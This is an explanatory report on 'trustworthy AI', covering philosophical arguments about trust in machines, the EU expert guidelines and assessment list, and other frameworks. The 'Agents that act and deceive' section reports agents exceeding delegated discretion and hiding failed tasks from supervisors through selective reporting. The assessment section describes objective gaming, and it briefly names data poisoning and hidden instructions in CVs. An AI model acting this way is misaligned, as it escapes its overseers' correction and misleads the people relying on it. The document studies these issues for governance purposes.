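Several replies reject the first step of the argument, that trustworthiness requires motives or moral obligations. Climbers say they trust a rope, and they feel more than disappointment when it fails. According to Nguyen, climbers who trust a rope have stopped asking whether it will hold. He calls this kind of trust an "unquestioning attitude" and thinks people can take it towards the ground, their own memory or a search engine. This attitude makes life manageable, because people couldn't get much done if they had to test the pavement before every step.

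Nguyen is probably right that this attitude exists and that it goes beyond ordinary reliance. A walker crossing a muddy field has to rely on the ground but keeps checking it. That doesn't settle whether people should trust AI in Nguyen's sense. The title of an article by the philosopher Jonathan Tallant, *You can trust the ladder, but you shouldn't*, sums up the problem. Human oversight of an AI system requires somebody to keep asking whether its results are right, so it stops working if the supermarket employee in charge of the CV tool comes to trust the tool in this way.

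The philosophers Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations, and they think an artefact can have obligations of a kind. *Beyond the algorithm* explains that, in their view, these obligations come from what the artefact's designers made it to do and what it has a history of doing successfully. An AI system strongly disposed to do both would be as trustworthy as possible. Good will would add something but is not essential.

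This makes sense of the phrase "trustworthy AI", but somebody still has to choose the system's function. A face-recognition system made to identify protesters could fulfil its function perfectly. The police would then have good reason to call it trustworthy, even though protesters would have more reason to fear it the better it worked. Metzinger similarly warned that good, robust AI would help an untrustworthy government or corporation behave unethically more effectively.

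Zanotti and colleagues begin with the purpose of the phrase "trustworthy AI", which is to cover faults that "reliable AI", the term Ryan prefers, does not cover well. A skin-cancer detector, for example, can be accurate on average and still fail patients with dark skin, or give a diagnosis that no one can explain. They propose that trust in AI differs from trust in people, but that in both cases somebody is vulnerable and wants some assurance beyond reliability. Between friends, that assurance comes from the friend's obligations, while with an AI system it comes from features such as fairness, transparency and respect for people's autonomy. *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* supports this approach, arguing that Ryan applies standards for trust between people to AI without showing that they are appropriate.

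This is the best defence of the phrase, since "trustworthy" can mean one thing when said of a friend and another when said of a machine. It also shows how much the label leaves for others to decide. Zanotti and colleagues acknowledge that developers often have to trade accuracy against explainability. A hospital might prefer the more accurate tool, and a patient might prefer the one whose diagnosis a doctor can check. Developers can build either tool, but the word "trustworthy" does not determine who should make that choice.

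### Trusting the people behind the machine

Another reply is to accept that machines cannot be trustworthy and treat "trustworthy AI" as shorthand for the trustworthiness of the people behind it. Somebody who walks across a bridge trusts the people who built and maintain it. Similarly, *Ethics of AI in Medicine* describes "trusting AI" as a metaphor for trusting those who design or use it.

*Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'* (Freiman, 2022) traces the dispute to philosophers' theories of trust, which were built around relations between people. Baier stressed betrayal, Hardin stressed the risk that the other person will abuse their discretion, and Karen Jones wrote that trust is not an attitude people can adopt towards machinery. Anyone who starts from these ideas will naturally find trustworthy AI absurd. Other philosophers think the theories are too narrow, since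 people also seem to trust artificial limbs, guide dogs and institutions.

Freiman largely shares the critics' worry that talk of "trustworthy AI" puts responsibility in the wrong place. But he doubts that they will persuade governments and companies to say "reliable AI" instead, because "trustworthy AI" is already so widely used. He does not argue that the phrase's popularity makes it accurate. He would rather the critics examined the people and institutions behind AI, including how much power those institutions have and whom they exclude.

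The guidelines are broader than the slogan suggests. Ryan notes that the expert group wanted trust to extend to the technology, the people and organisations behind it, and the wider system in which they use it. He objects only to including the technology. In *On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust and Technological Reliability*, Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues (2026) include the technology, but as part of a network of relations. They attribute trustworthiness to the whole network, in which people still play a fundamental part.

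Nguyen objects to treating trust in AI as shorthand for trust in its developers. A climber deciding whether to use an old rope needs to know the rope's condition after years of wear, not whether the manufacturer meant well. Likewise, the developers of a machine-learning system may not understand why it works, so trusting them does not settle whether to believe its output.

He is right that good intentions are not enough, but a patient cannot inspect a cancer detector the way a climber can inspect a rope, and a job applicant may never learn that a CV tool exists. Both depend on someone else to inspect the system competently and report the result truthfully. So even to judge whether a machine is reliable, most people have to decide whom to believe.

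### Agents that act and deceive

The argument's second step, that AI has no motives, seemed easier to defend when philosophers first made it. In 2020, Ryan limited his argument to narrow AI, meaning systems for specific tasks, because he considered more general AI speculative. Three years later, Zanotti and colleagues still treated AI with real intentions as a conjecture. Today's agents can take on unfamiliar tasks, make plans and carry them out with little help.

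*Assistant or Actor?* (2026), which examines how students delegate work to an AI agent, shows what changes when a system can act as well as advise. With a system that only gives advice, users have to judge whether the advice is correct. If an agent sends an email or changes a file, they also have to judge whether it should have done so. For example, an agent may send a well-written email that the user didn't want sent. This resembles Baier's babysitter more than Kant's walk, because the user gave the agent some discretion and the agent exceeded it.

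Some models also deceive people in tests. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* distinguishes strategic deception from ordinary failures of reliability. Unlike a broken thermometer, an agent that conceals a failed task from its supervisor may be working very well, but towards the wrong end. It can mislead someone without stating anything false, by choosing which facts to report. "Unreliable" seems too weak a word for this, and if an AI system can be called untrustworthy, it is hard to insist that one could never be called trustworthy.

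Philosophers have not settled how far the concept of trust applies to AI. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) connects honesty to trust and applies the concept of honesty to AI that people treat as a proper object of trust, as some researchers propose to treat Anthropic's model Claude. On the same view, the kind of "Scientist AI" that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed could be neither honest nor dishonest, because it would not be an agent. However, a developer might be wrong to treat a model as a proper object of trust, because a model can behave deceptively when training has rewarded that behaviour, without caring about the person it deceives.

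Deceptive agents therefore weaken the part of the objection about motives, at least if a motive is whatever makes an agent pursue one end over another. They weaken the part about responsibility much less. Bryson points out that legal penalties work because people suffer when they lose money, status or freedom, and that nobody knows how to build an AI system that penalties would deter in the same way. She warns that giving AI legal personhood would create "the ultimate shell company" for its owners to hide behind. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, an advocacy group sued OpenAI, and it would have gained nothing by suing the agents.

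If developers one day built an agent with real good will, the people it affected might be right to trust it. They would still be like Pettit's slave with the kind master, though, unless they could refuse its decisions. The agent's good character would be a reason to give it some tasks, but it would not give the agent, or the company that owned it, a right to decide which ones.

### Why a test of the product is not enough

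If trust in AI is mostly trust in institutions, the product's properties alone cannot show that the trust is well placed. Two supermarket chains might buy the same CV-ranking tool. One tells applicants about the tool, has a person review complaints and publishes its error rates, while the other keeps the tool secret and ignores complaints. An assessment of the software would give the same result for both chains, but applicants would have much better reason to trust the first.

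A framework can reduce this problem by also assessing how organisations use AI. But this would require predicting whether the supermarket will behave well next year, after a change of management, and checking whether the assessor is independent of the firm that pays for the assessment. According to Freiman, the philosophers Gernot Rieder, Judith Simon and Pak-Hang Wong go further and doubt that anyone can sell trustworthy AI as a ready-made label. They think people should ultimately trust only the democratic and political culture around a product.

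Many of the people affected by AI have not decided to trust anyone. In Baier's account, people who trust accept their vulnerability. Ryan notes that people can also be vulnerable to AI without having chosen to delegate anything to it. An applicant who needs a job has to send a CV to the supermarket whatever they think of its software. The Dutch parents did not entrust their savings to the tax office's risk model, and most could not have known that it existed. When people have no choice, their compliance is not evidence that they trust the system, and assuring them that it deserves trust does not give them a choice.

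### Organised distrust

Democracies have long had ways to check powerful people whose motives nobody can see. Even popular governments must face election every few years, and courts can review a minister's decision without first showing that the minister is dishonest. These checks are a form of organised distrust, and they work whether or not anyone trusts the people in power. *Reciprocal trust and distrust in artificial intelligence systems* draws on Hardin, the sociologist Piotr Sztompka and the political theorist Mark Warren for the idea that distrust, exercised through proper oversight, prevents misbehaviour and keeps institutions in check.

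Ryan retells an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter in which a sexist employer treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal punishment. The women can rely on him but cannot trust him, and Ryan uses the example to show what reliance lacks. From a political point of view, the arrangement is also a success, because the law protects the women without having to make their employer a better person.

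Control of this kind partly replaces trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the more people monitor and constrain someone, the less they trust that person. Bryson wants AI companies to keep records of their code, data and tests for this reason, and to be liable for damage unless they can prove they took proper care. The White House accord, by contrast, requires a good deal of trust, since the companies' safety reports go only to their own boards.

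Organised distrust has limits. A lecture on a University of Cambridge website argues that every guarantee is incomplete, so at some point people "just have to trust". If an inspector checks the company, somebody has to check the inspector, and so on. Democracies cannot escape this problem, but they can make it less dangerous by dividing power, so that a court, a journalist or a rival party might expose an inspector's mistake. Citizens then need to trust only that these bodies will not all fail at once.

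In the Dutch benefits scandal, checks on the tax office existed, but for years the people in charge of them trusted the office too much to use them properly.

More checking can also make matters worse. O'Neill observes that polls generally showed public trust falling during the decades when Britain and other countries were adding systems of accountability. Some of these systems distorted the work they were supposed to improve, as when schools taught to the test. Others produced reports that only experts could understand. A 300-page technical file on the CV tool might satisfy an inspector but be useless to a rejected applicant, who needs to know that software ranked the application, what it got wrong and who can change the result.

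## What the EU guidelines require, and how other frameworks differ

The EU's guidelines, written by 52 experts, were meant to turn the idea of deserving trust into instructions that a software firm could follow. They start with three components of trustworthy AI, then set out four ethical principles, seven requirements based on those principles, and questions for organisations to ask themselves. After trials with companies, the High-Level Expert Group on AI published the revised questions as *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020).

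The experts wrote for "AI practitioners", which according to Smuha means anyone who develops, deploys or uses AI other than as a consumer or end-user. The term therefore covers a supermarket chain that uses software to rank job applicants, but not the applicants themselves.

### Lawful, ethical and robust

Under the guidelines, AI is trustworthy if it is lawful, ethical and robust. Lawful AI complies with all applicable laws. Ethical AI also respects principles and values that no law enforces. Robust AI does not cause accidental harm, either through a technical fault or because it is unsuited to its setting. A hospital program that flags urgent patients could pass every technical test and still be dangerous on a ward where the nurses are too busy to question it.

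In its draft of December 2018, the High-Level Expert Group on AI named only two components: an "ethical purpose", which included obeying the law, and technical robustness. The final guidelines of 2019 listed lawfulness separately, which made it clearer that ethical conduct adds to legal duties and does not replace them. But the experts assumed that practitioners would obey the law, and explained only how to make AI ethical and robust. The EU did not yet have a law on AI, so obeying the law in 2019 meant following general rules, such as those on data protection, discrimination and product safety.

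Smuha recalls that the experts were divided over whether to discuss artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do almost any intellectual task as well as a person, and that the public comments on the draft were just as divided. Some readers found the draft too negative about AI, and others found it too optimistic. The draft stated that "on the whole, AI's benefits outweigh its risks".

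### Four principles, and what to do when they conflict

The experts took their four principles from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and from international human rights law.

Respect for human autonomy means that people who deal with AI can still make up their own minds and take part in democratic life. A chatbot would violate this principle if it pretended to have feelings to manipulate a lonely customer into continuing to pay for it.

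Prevention of harm covers mental as well as physical harm. The EU guidelines say practitioners should take particular care where one side has much more power or information than the other, as is often the case between employers and employees or between governments and citizens.

Fairness has a substantive part and a procedural part, and the Dutch tax office failed to meet either. Practitioners should distribute the benefits and burdens of AI justly and avoid discrimination. They should also let people challenge a decision and get it corrected, which is possible only if people can find out who is responsible for it.

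Explicability means that practitioners are open about what a system is for and what it can do, and explain its decisions to the people affected as far as they can. The experts accept that practitioners cannot always explain why a system produced a particular result, and for those cases they recommend other safeguards, such as records that let an investigator trace what happened. The more a mistake could hurt someone, the more explanation practitioners owe them. Someone who loses a benefit needs an explanation far more than someone who gets a bad film recommendation.

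The experts did not rank the principles and acknowledged that the principles can conflict. Their example is predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crimes will happen or who will commit them. It might protect potential victims from harm, but it can involve surveillance that restricts other people's freedom. The experts recommend that practitioners resolve such conflicts through reasoning and evidence instead of intuition, and that societies set up "accountable deliberation" to deal with them.

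Some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute, so practitioners may not weigh them against other benefits. If practitioners cannot find an ethically acceptable compromise, they should not proceed with the system "in that form". This is one of the few places where the guidelines prohibit a system, but the prohibition is limited because the developer may redesign the system and try again, and also judges whether a compromise is acceptable.

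### The seven requirements

The requirements apply throughout a system's life, from design to permanent shutdown. Developers should build systems that meet them, and deployers should make sure that the systems they use do so. Practitioners should tell end-users and the wider public about the requirements, and both groups should be able to ask for compliance.

Smuha lists the parts of each requirement:

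| Requirement | Parts |
|---|---|
| 1. Human agency and oversight | Fundamental rights; human agency; human oversight |
| 2. Technical robustness and safety | Resistance to attack; fallback plans and general safety; accuracy; reliability and reproducibility |
| 3. Privacy and data governance | Respect for privacy; quality and integrity of data; access to data |
| 4. Transparency | Traceability; explainability; communication |
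| 5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Avoiding unfair bias; accessibility and universal design; stakeholder participation |
| 6. Societal and environmental well-being | Sustainability; social impact; society and democracy |
| 7. Accountability | Auditability; minimising and reporting harm; trade-offs; redress |

Under the first requirement, developers of a system that might violate fundamental rights should assess the risk before they build it, including whether they can reduce the interference with people's rights or justify it as necessary in a democratic society. Users should know enough about a system to question it and should not rely on it too much. The experts also point out that EU data protection law already gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to purely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them.

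### Three kinds of human oversight

The experts distinguish three kinds of oversight by how closely a person is involved:

- **Human in the loop:** a person can intervene in every decision the system makes. A recruiter might have to approve each rejection before the applicant hears about it.
- **Human on the loop:** a person can intervene while developers are designing the system and then monitors how it works. A personnel manager might check every month whom the tool is rejecting, without looking at each case.
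- **Human in command:** a person oversees the system's activity as a whole, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and decides when and how to use it. The head of personnel might use the tool for warehouse jobs but not for apprenticeships.

The experts say that having a human in the loop is often neither possible nor desirable. A company wouldn't want an employee to read every message before the spam filter deletes it, for example. Human review can also become a formality, since a recruiter who has to review 500 rejections in an afternoon will probably approve them all.

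The person in command can decide not to use the system in a particular situation. This is the closest of the three kinds of oversight to political control, because it covers whether to use AI as well as how. But the person in command normally works for the organisation that wants to use the system. The applicants did not choose the head of personnel and cannot vote for a new one.

The High-Level Expert Group on AI adds that public enforcers must be able to oversee AI systems within their legal mandate. It treats oversight as one of several safeguards, so the less control people have over a system, the more its developers should test it and the stricter the rules for running it should be. By that standard, an AI agent that works for hours without supervision needs far more testing than a program that suggests the next word in an email.

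### Robustness, data, transparency and fairness

Robust systems have to withstand attacks as well as accidents. An attacker might add false examples to a system's training data ("data poisoning"), or design an input that looks normal to people but causes the system to make a mistake ("model evasion"). In "model inversion", an attacker queries a trained model to work out what was in its training data, which may include private information. Developers should also prepare a fallback, such as handing control to a person when something goes wrong.

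The experts separate accuracy from reliability and reproducibility. An accurate system is right most of the time, a reliable one behaves as expected even with unfamiliar inputs, and a reproducible one gives much the same result when somebody repeats a test. They warn that a single accuracy figure can mislead. If ten of 1,000 claims are fraudulent, a fraud detector that labels every claim honest is 99% accurate. Developers should therefore count missed cases and false alarms separately.

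Privacy covers both the information people give a system and what the system infers about them, such as an illness inferred from their shopping. Practitioners should check the quality of their data, because a model trained on biased records is likely to repeat the bias. They should also decide which employees may see personal data and log who does.

To be transparent, developers should document which data and model version led to a result. They should also tell people when they are dealing with AI and how often it is wrong. European Commission guidance extends this openness to a company's business model, so people can learn, for example, that a shopping assistant earns a commission on what it recommends.

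Besides avoiding discrimination, fairness in the requirements means that a system should be accessible to people with disabilities, and that practitioners should consult those it may affect, directly or indirectly, both before and after it goes into use. For AI at work, this means informing and consulting employees throughout the process. The experts call such consultation "advisable", which is weaker than the binding say people would have under "strong" democratic control.

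### Society, democracy and accountability

The sixth requirement covers effects that no individual user would notice. Practitioners should estimate a system's energy use and emissions, including those of its suppliers. They should also ask whether the system could harm people's relationships or cause workers to lose their skills, as happened to the social workers in Kentucky.

Under the heading "society and democracy", they should look at its effects on institutions and society, with special care in politics and elections. The High-Level Expert Group on AI gives as examples AI that spreads fake news, divides the electorate into groups or makes totalitarian behaviour easier. The makers of a tool that writes a different campaign message for each voter would have to consider what happens when voters no longer hear the same promises.

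The experts thus treat democracy mainly as something practitioners must not damage. A developer meets this part of the requirement by identifying possible harm to democratic institutions and taking steps to reduce it, and does not need those institutions' permission for the system.

The seventh requirement, accountability, applies both before and after something goes wrong. Auditors from inside or outside the organisation should be able to examine a system's algorithms, data and design. Independent auditors should be able to do this if the system affects fundamental rights or safety, although the company need not publish its trade secrets. Practitioners should identify and reduce possible harm, and protect whistle-blowers, campaign groups and trade unions that report legitimate concerns.

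When two requirements conflict, practitioners should say so openly, identify the interests at stake, and evaluate the risk each option poses to safety and fundamental rights. They should document the reasons for their choice. Whoever makes the choice remains accountable for it and should keep checking whether it still makes sense.

People harmed by a system should have an accessible way to get redress. The experts recommend "redress by design", which means planning from the start how to find and correct "wrong decisions taken by a perfectly functioning system". A system can do exactly what its designers intended and still wrong somebody. When the Dutch tax office reclaimed a whole year's allowance over a small error, for example, the harm came from a rule that officials were applying correctly.

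### The assessment list

The expert group tested its first set of questions between June and December 2019. More than 350 stakeholders took part, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment* (2020), and the group held in-depth interviews with fifty companies. It released the final list as a document and an online tool.

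An organisation that uses the list should first assess how the system affects fundamental rights. For instance, it asks whether the system could discriminate by sex, ethnic origin, religion, disability or age, and whether the organisation has a process for correcting this. It then answers questions on each of the seven requirements, ideally with a team that includes developers, data scientists, lawyers, managers, the people who buy the system and the staff who will work with it. Team members can come from outside the organisation.

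To answer some questions, an organisation needs real information, such as how exposed its system is to cyberattacks. Others are easier to satisfy. For example, the only question on stakeholder participation is whether the organisation considered a way to include as many stakeholders as possible, so a firm that considered one and rejected it could truthfully answer yes.

A few questions are still relevant. For example, developers of a system that keeps learning should consider whether it might find "novel or unusual methods to score well on its objective function", meaning that it might learn to cheat. A customer-service agent rewarded for closing complaints quickly might learn to close them without resolving them.

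The list has no pass mark, and no authority checks the answers. Organisations may leave out questions or add their own. The High-Level Expert Group on AI states that it does not guarantee that a system assessed with the list meets the seven requirements, and that its members accept no liability for losses. This is reasonable for a tool meant to provoke thought, but it means a company cannot honestly present a completed list as a certificate.

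### A recruitment tool goes through the list

Suppose a software firm built the supermarket's CV tool by adjusting a general-purpose language model, using 40,000 old applications to several supermarket chains and records of whom the chains hired. The tool scores each new CV from 0 to 100, and recruiters look only at the top fifth. The supermarket wants to see a completed assessment before it signs a contract.

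| Requirement | A question from the list, reworded | What the firm should document |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Have the people in charge had training in how to oversee the system? | Who can change a score or suspend the tool, and how often recruiters overrule it |
| Technical robustness and safety | Which kinds of attack could succeed? | Tests with CVs that contain hidden instructions to the model; how many good applicants the tool rejects |
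| Privacy and data governance | Have you kept personal data to a minimum? | Which parts of a CV the tool uses, who can see them and when the firm deletes them |
| Transparency | Can you trace which data and rules led to a recommendation? | The version of the model, a log of every score and the notice to applicants |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Did you consider other definitions of fairness before choosing yours? | The chosen definition and the results for different groups of applicants |
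| Societal and environmental well-being | Did you consult the affected workers and their representatives in advance? | Talks with recruiters and their union; the tool's energy use |
| Accountability | Can independent third parties audit the system? | Access for auditors, a complaints procedure and the reasons for any trade-offs |

The firm will have trouble with traceability. It can log every score its tool produces, but it did not train the underlying language model, and the largest developers no longer disclose much about how they train theirs. RAi UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by a British research programme and a European industry association, describes a related difficulty. Engineers traditionally test a system for the specific conditions in which it will operate, but a general-purpose model's uses are too varied and unpredictable for anyone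 to test them all. The firm can test the model for ranking CVs, but it would have to repeat the tests whenever the developer updated it.

The experts say that the people affected by a decision should understand it well enough to contest it, but the list's two questions on explainability are about users, who in this case are the supermarket's recruiters. The firm could explain every score to the recruiters and answer yes to both questions without explaining anything to applicants. A conscientious firm would notice the gap and write an explanation for applicants too.

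The hardest conflict is between privacy and fairness. Suppose 20% of all applicants reach the shortlist, but only 12% of disabled applicants do. The tool may have learned from past hiring decisions to mark people down for gaps in their employment, which some disabled applicants have because they were ill. It could do this without reading the word "disability" in any CV. The equality committee of PACE, the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, warns that AI can make discrimination "less visible and more difficult to challenge", and this would be an example.

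To find the problem, the firm has to know which applicants are disabled. But data protection law treats health information as especially sensitive, and under the third requirement the firm should use as little personal data as possible. If it doesn't collect this information, it protects the applicants' privacy but can't tell whether its tool discriminates against disabled applicants.

Asking for volunteers is a compromise, but it works only if enough people agree. If 30 disabled applicants volunteer and the general shortlisting rate is 20%, the firm would expect six of them on the shortlist. If only four reach it, the firm cannot conclude much, because chance alone would produce a result that low about one time in four. With 600 volunteers, the firm would expect 120 on the shortlist, and a result of 72 would be strong evidence that something was wrong. But the firm would then hold health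 information about 600 people who had applied for supermarket jobs.

The firm could reduce the risk by storing this information separately from names, letting only the testing team see it and deleting it after the test. It would still have to decide how much privacy to give up for greater certainty. Under the guidelines, it should identify the conflict, weigh the risks to applicants' rights and record its reasons. Two firms could make opposite choices and both comply if each had good reasons.

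Even with perfect data, the firm would have to choose what fairness means. Suppose that 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply for 400 places on the shortlist, and 500 of the women and 300 of the men have a food-safety certificate the job requires. The firm could give every qualified applicant the same 50% chance. The shortlist would then contain 250 women and 150 men, so women would be more likely than men to reach it. If the firm instead selected 200 women and 200 men, qualified men would have a 67% chance and qualified women only 40%.

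Improving the software cannot make it satisfy both definitions with these applicants. The expert group sensibly suggests that the firm consult the affected communities about which definition is right. It does not say what the firm should do if the communities disagree with each other or with the supermarket that is paying for the tool.

### Four other frameworks

Governments and international organisations have written many other frameworks for AI. RAi UK finds that they broadly agree on values such as fairness, transparency, accountability, privacy and human oversight. It also finds that organisations everywhere struggle to put these values into practice, that checking compliance is expensive for small firms, and that the checks can turn into "box-ticking". The frameworks differ more in who judges whether AI meets the standard and what happens if it does not.

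The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted its AI principles in May 2019 and revised them in May 2024. Under the principles, AI should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights and democratic values, and be transparent, robust and safe, and those who develop or operate it should be accountable for it. In the 2024 revision, governments added that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that threatens to cause undue harm. The principles are not legally binding. The United States has supported them since 2019, during Donald Trump's first term.

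The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department, published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework describes trustworthy AI as valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable, protective of privacy, and fair. It recommends that organisations set rules and assign responsibilities for AI ("govern"), work out where a system could cause harm ("map"), test for it ("measure") and act on the results ("manage"). Each organisation decides how much risk to accept. If a system's risk is unacceptable, the framework recommends that the organisation stop developing or using it until the risk can be managed.

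When Trump returned to office in January 2025, he revoked Biden's main executive order on AI, which had directed federal agencies to build on NIST's work. In July 2025 his administration's AI Action Plan called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI framework. An elected government is entitled to revise its own advice, but because the framework is only advice, a president can change the official American account of trustworthy AI without asking Congress.

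All 193 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. It addresses governments first and companies second. The member states agreed that nobody should use AI for mass surveillance or social scoring (rating people on their general behaviour), that people should not leave life-and-death decisions to AI, and that the public should be able to take part in governing AI. But governments face no penalty for ignoring the recommendation, and some of the states that approved it practised mass surveillance. The United States rejoined UNESCO in 2023, but the State Department announced in July 2025 that the country would leave again at the end of December 2026.

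The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, negotiated a treaty instead. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law (Council of Europe, 2024) opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Countries that join must ensure people can obtain a remedy when AI violates their human rights, and must prevent the use of AI to undermine democratic institutions. They must also ensure public discussion of important questions about AI and consider whether to ban uses incompatible with human rights or democracy.

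| | OECD principles | NIST framework | UNESCO recommendation | Council of Europe convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What must be trustworthy?** | AI systems and the conduct of those who develop or operate them | AI systems, measured by seven characteristics | AI systems throughout their lives, including those that governments use | The treaty's test is whether the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law |
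| **Who judges?** | Governments and organisations themselves | The organisation that develops or uses the system | Governments, which report to UNESCO | National courts and oversight bodies; the member countries review each other's progress |
| **What follows from failure?** | Criticism from other governments | Nothing, unless a law or contract requires compliance | Criticism | A country breaks international law, and victims can seek a remedy in its courts |
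| **Where does democracy appear?** | As a value to respect | As one example of what AI might harm | As public participation in governing AI | As one of the three things the treaty protects |

The convention is the only framework that makes democracy a legal obligation or could force a reluctant government to act, but it has large gaps. Governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover national defence, so it could not have settled the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Each country may also choose how to deal with private companies. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records three approaches: Norway will apply the treaty's principles to companies directly, the EU will do so through the AI Act, and Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures".

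The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is not yet in force. The European Parliament approved it in 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The EU ratified it on 15 May at a meeting in Chișinău, Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026). In late October the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but only the EU had ratified it.

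According to LexBlog, the treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so it counts towards the five but not the three. Fifteen of the other signatories are member states, and none had ratified by late October. Once the treaty has the ratifications it needs, three months must pass, and it enters into force on the first day of the following month. If the last required ratification came in December 2026, that day would be 1 April 2027. The United States signed under President Joe Biden but would not be bound unless it also ratified.

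## Where the EU guidelines fall short of democratic accountability

National governments negotiated the Council of Europe's treaty, and elected parliaments can refuse to ratify it. The European Commission instead chose 52 experts to write the EU's guidelines, gave them nine months and welcomed the text they delivered. The five accountability questions therefore apply both to the experts who wrote the guidelines and to the companies that follow them.

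### Who chose the experts

The Commission published a call for experts in March 2018 and picked the expert group's members itself, aiming for a balance of gender, age and nationality. They came from 28 countries, and 44% were women, according to Smuha. Voters had authorised them only very indirectly, through the governments and the Parliament that appoint the Commission. This is normal for the Commission's expert groups, of which there are around 700, and the Commission is free to ignore their advice.

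The number of seats given to companies was more controversial. In *No red lines*, the journalists Klöver and Fanta counted 23 members from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM. Including industry associations, business had 26 of the 52 seats. The group also included ten organisations working on consumer protection and civil rights, but only four experts in ethics.

Two other counts differ from this one, but business is the largest group in all three. Thomas Metzinger, the philosopher who called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", was one of those four. In slides that the European Parliament published, he also counted 23 companies, but assigned 19 members to academia and 10 to civil society. *'Trustworthy AI' is not an appropriate framework*, which the ethicist Loi (2019) wrote with the campaign group AlgorithmWatch and Swiss researchers in response to the draft guidelines, counts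 24 business representatives, 17 academics, 5 members from civil society and 6 others.

Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC in the group, told Klöver and Fanta that the software company SAP in effect had three representatives: its own AI expert, the lobby association Digitaleurope, and the group's chairman, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, who sat on SAP's supervisory board. Pachl also found it remarkable that the group had no academic expert on data protection.

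Smuha replies that the group needed to include companies because they would be the ones carrying out the guidelines, which were voluntary. The rules of procedure also called for consensus, so no faction could impose its views on the rest. Any member could have refused to sign and written a dissenting opinion, but none did.

This is a good answer to the fear that industry dictated the text, but a weaker one to the fear that industry kept things out of it, because a consensus rule makes it easier to block a sentence than to add one. The group could vote if consensus failed, but 26 of its 52 members came from business, so if everyone voted, no proposal could win a majority without at least one business vote.

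The public had six weeks from 18 December 2018 to comment on the draft through an online form, and the experts met representatives of the member states in January. The more than 500 comments led to changes. For instance, the draft had promoted trustworthy AI "made in Europe", and after objections the experts extended the guidelines to all AI used in Europe, wherever it was made. They also published a summary of the comments and how they had dealt with them.

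The experts had explained themselves, as Bovens's definition of accountability requires, but the commenters could not impose consequences if they disliked the explanation. The commenters also did not represent the people whom AI affects. A trade association has staff to answer a consultation held over Christmas, while a rejected job applicant probably never heard of it.

### The uses that Metzinger wanted to rule out

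The group originally asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online fashion shop Zalando, to draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should reject whatever their benefits. The two held several workshops, and according to Klöver and Fanta, their list included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens as in China, automated identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that operate in disguise.

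Metzinger says industry members then pressed the group to delete the term "red lines" from the whole document. Pachl attributes the deletion mainly to Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of Digitaleurope, whose members include Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment, so this account comes from only one side of the dispute.

The published draft lets outsiders check part of it. In the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), all four uses appear under the heading "Critical concerns raised by AI", with a note that the members had not agreed on how concerning they were:

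- **Autonomous weapons:** The experts warned of an uncontrollable arms race and supported the European Parliament's call for a legally binding position. They added that such weapons could also reduce collateral damage.
- **Citizen scoring:** They objected to authorities rating people's moral character on a large scale, especially without a legitimate purpose. For narrower scores, such as those in schools, they wanted a transparent procedure and ideally a way to opt out.
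- **Identification:** They recommended assuming that people had not consented to automatic identification, but considered it desirable in some cases, such as detecting fraud or the financing of terrorism.
- **Disguised AI:** They wrote that people must always know whether they are dealing with a human being or a machine.

Only the last of these is close to a prohibition, so much of the softening had happened before the public saw the text. The experts asked the public how far these uses raised concerns, but did not present a list of proposed bans. If industry got such a list removed, it did so before the consultation began.

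One firm prohibition remained elsewhere in the draft, in a passage on citizens' rights: "Citizens should never be subject to systematic scoring by government." The final guidelines omit this sentence. They treat scoring as a question of whether it is justified and proportionate, so a government that thinks it has a good enough reason may go ahead. Removing that sentence supports Metzinger's complaint better than removing the words "red lines" does, because a document can prohibit something without using that term.

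The experts had a good reason to rewrite the sentence, since a ban on all scoring would be absurd. As Loi pointed out about the draft's treatment of scoring, schools grade pupils, lenders rate borrowers, and spam filters score people who send emails. But the sentence covered only systematic scoring by governments, and the experts could have defined that more precisely instead of dropping it.

Metzinger went further and told Klöver and Fanta that the final document had no non-negotiable ethical principles left. That is too strong, because the final guidelines still treat some rights as absolute and tell practitioners not to proceed with a system if they can't find an ethically acceptable compromise. Metzinger acknowledges in his slides that such situations can arise.

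The final text is firmer on conflicts between principles than the draft, which offered "no set way" to deal with them. Smuha explains that the experts added a section on trade-offs because commenters had asked for guidance.

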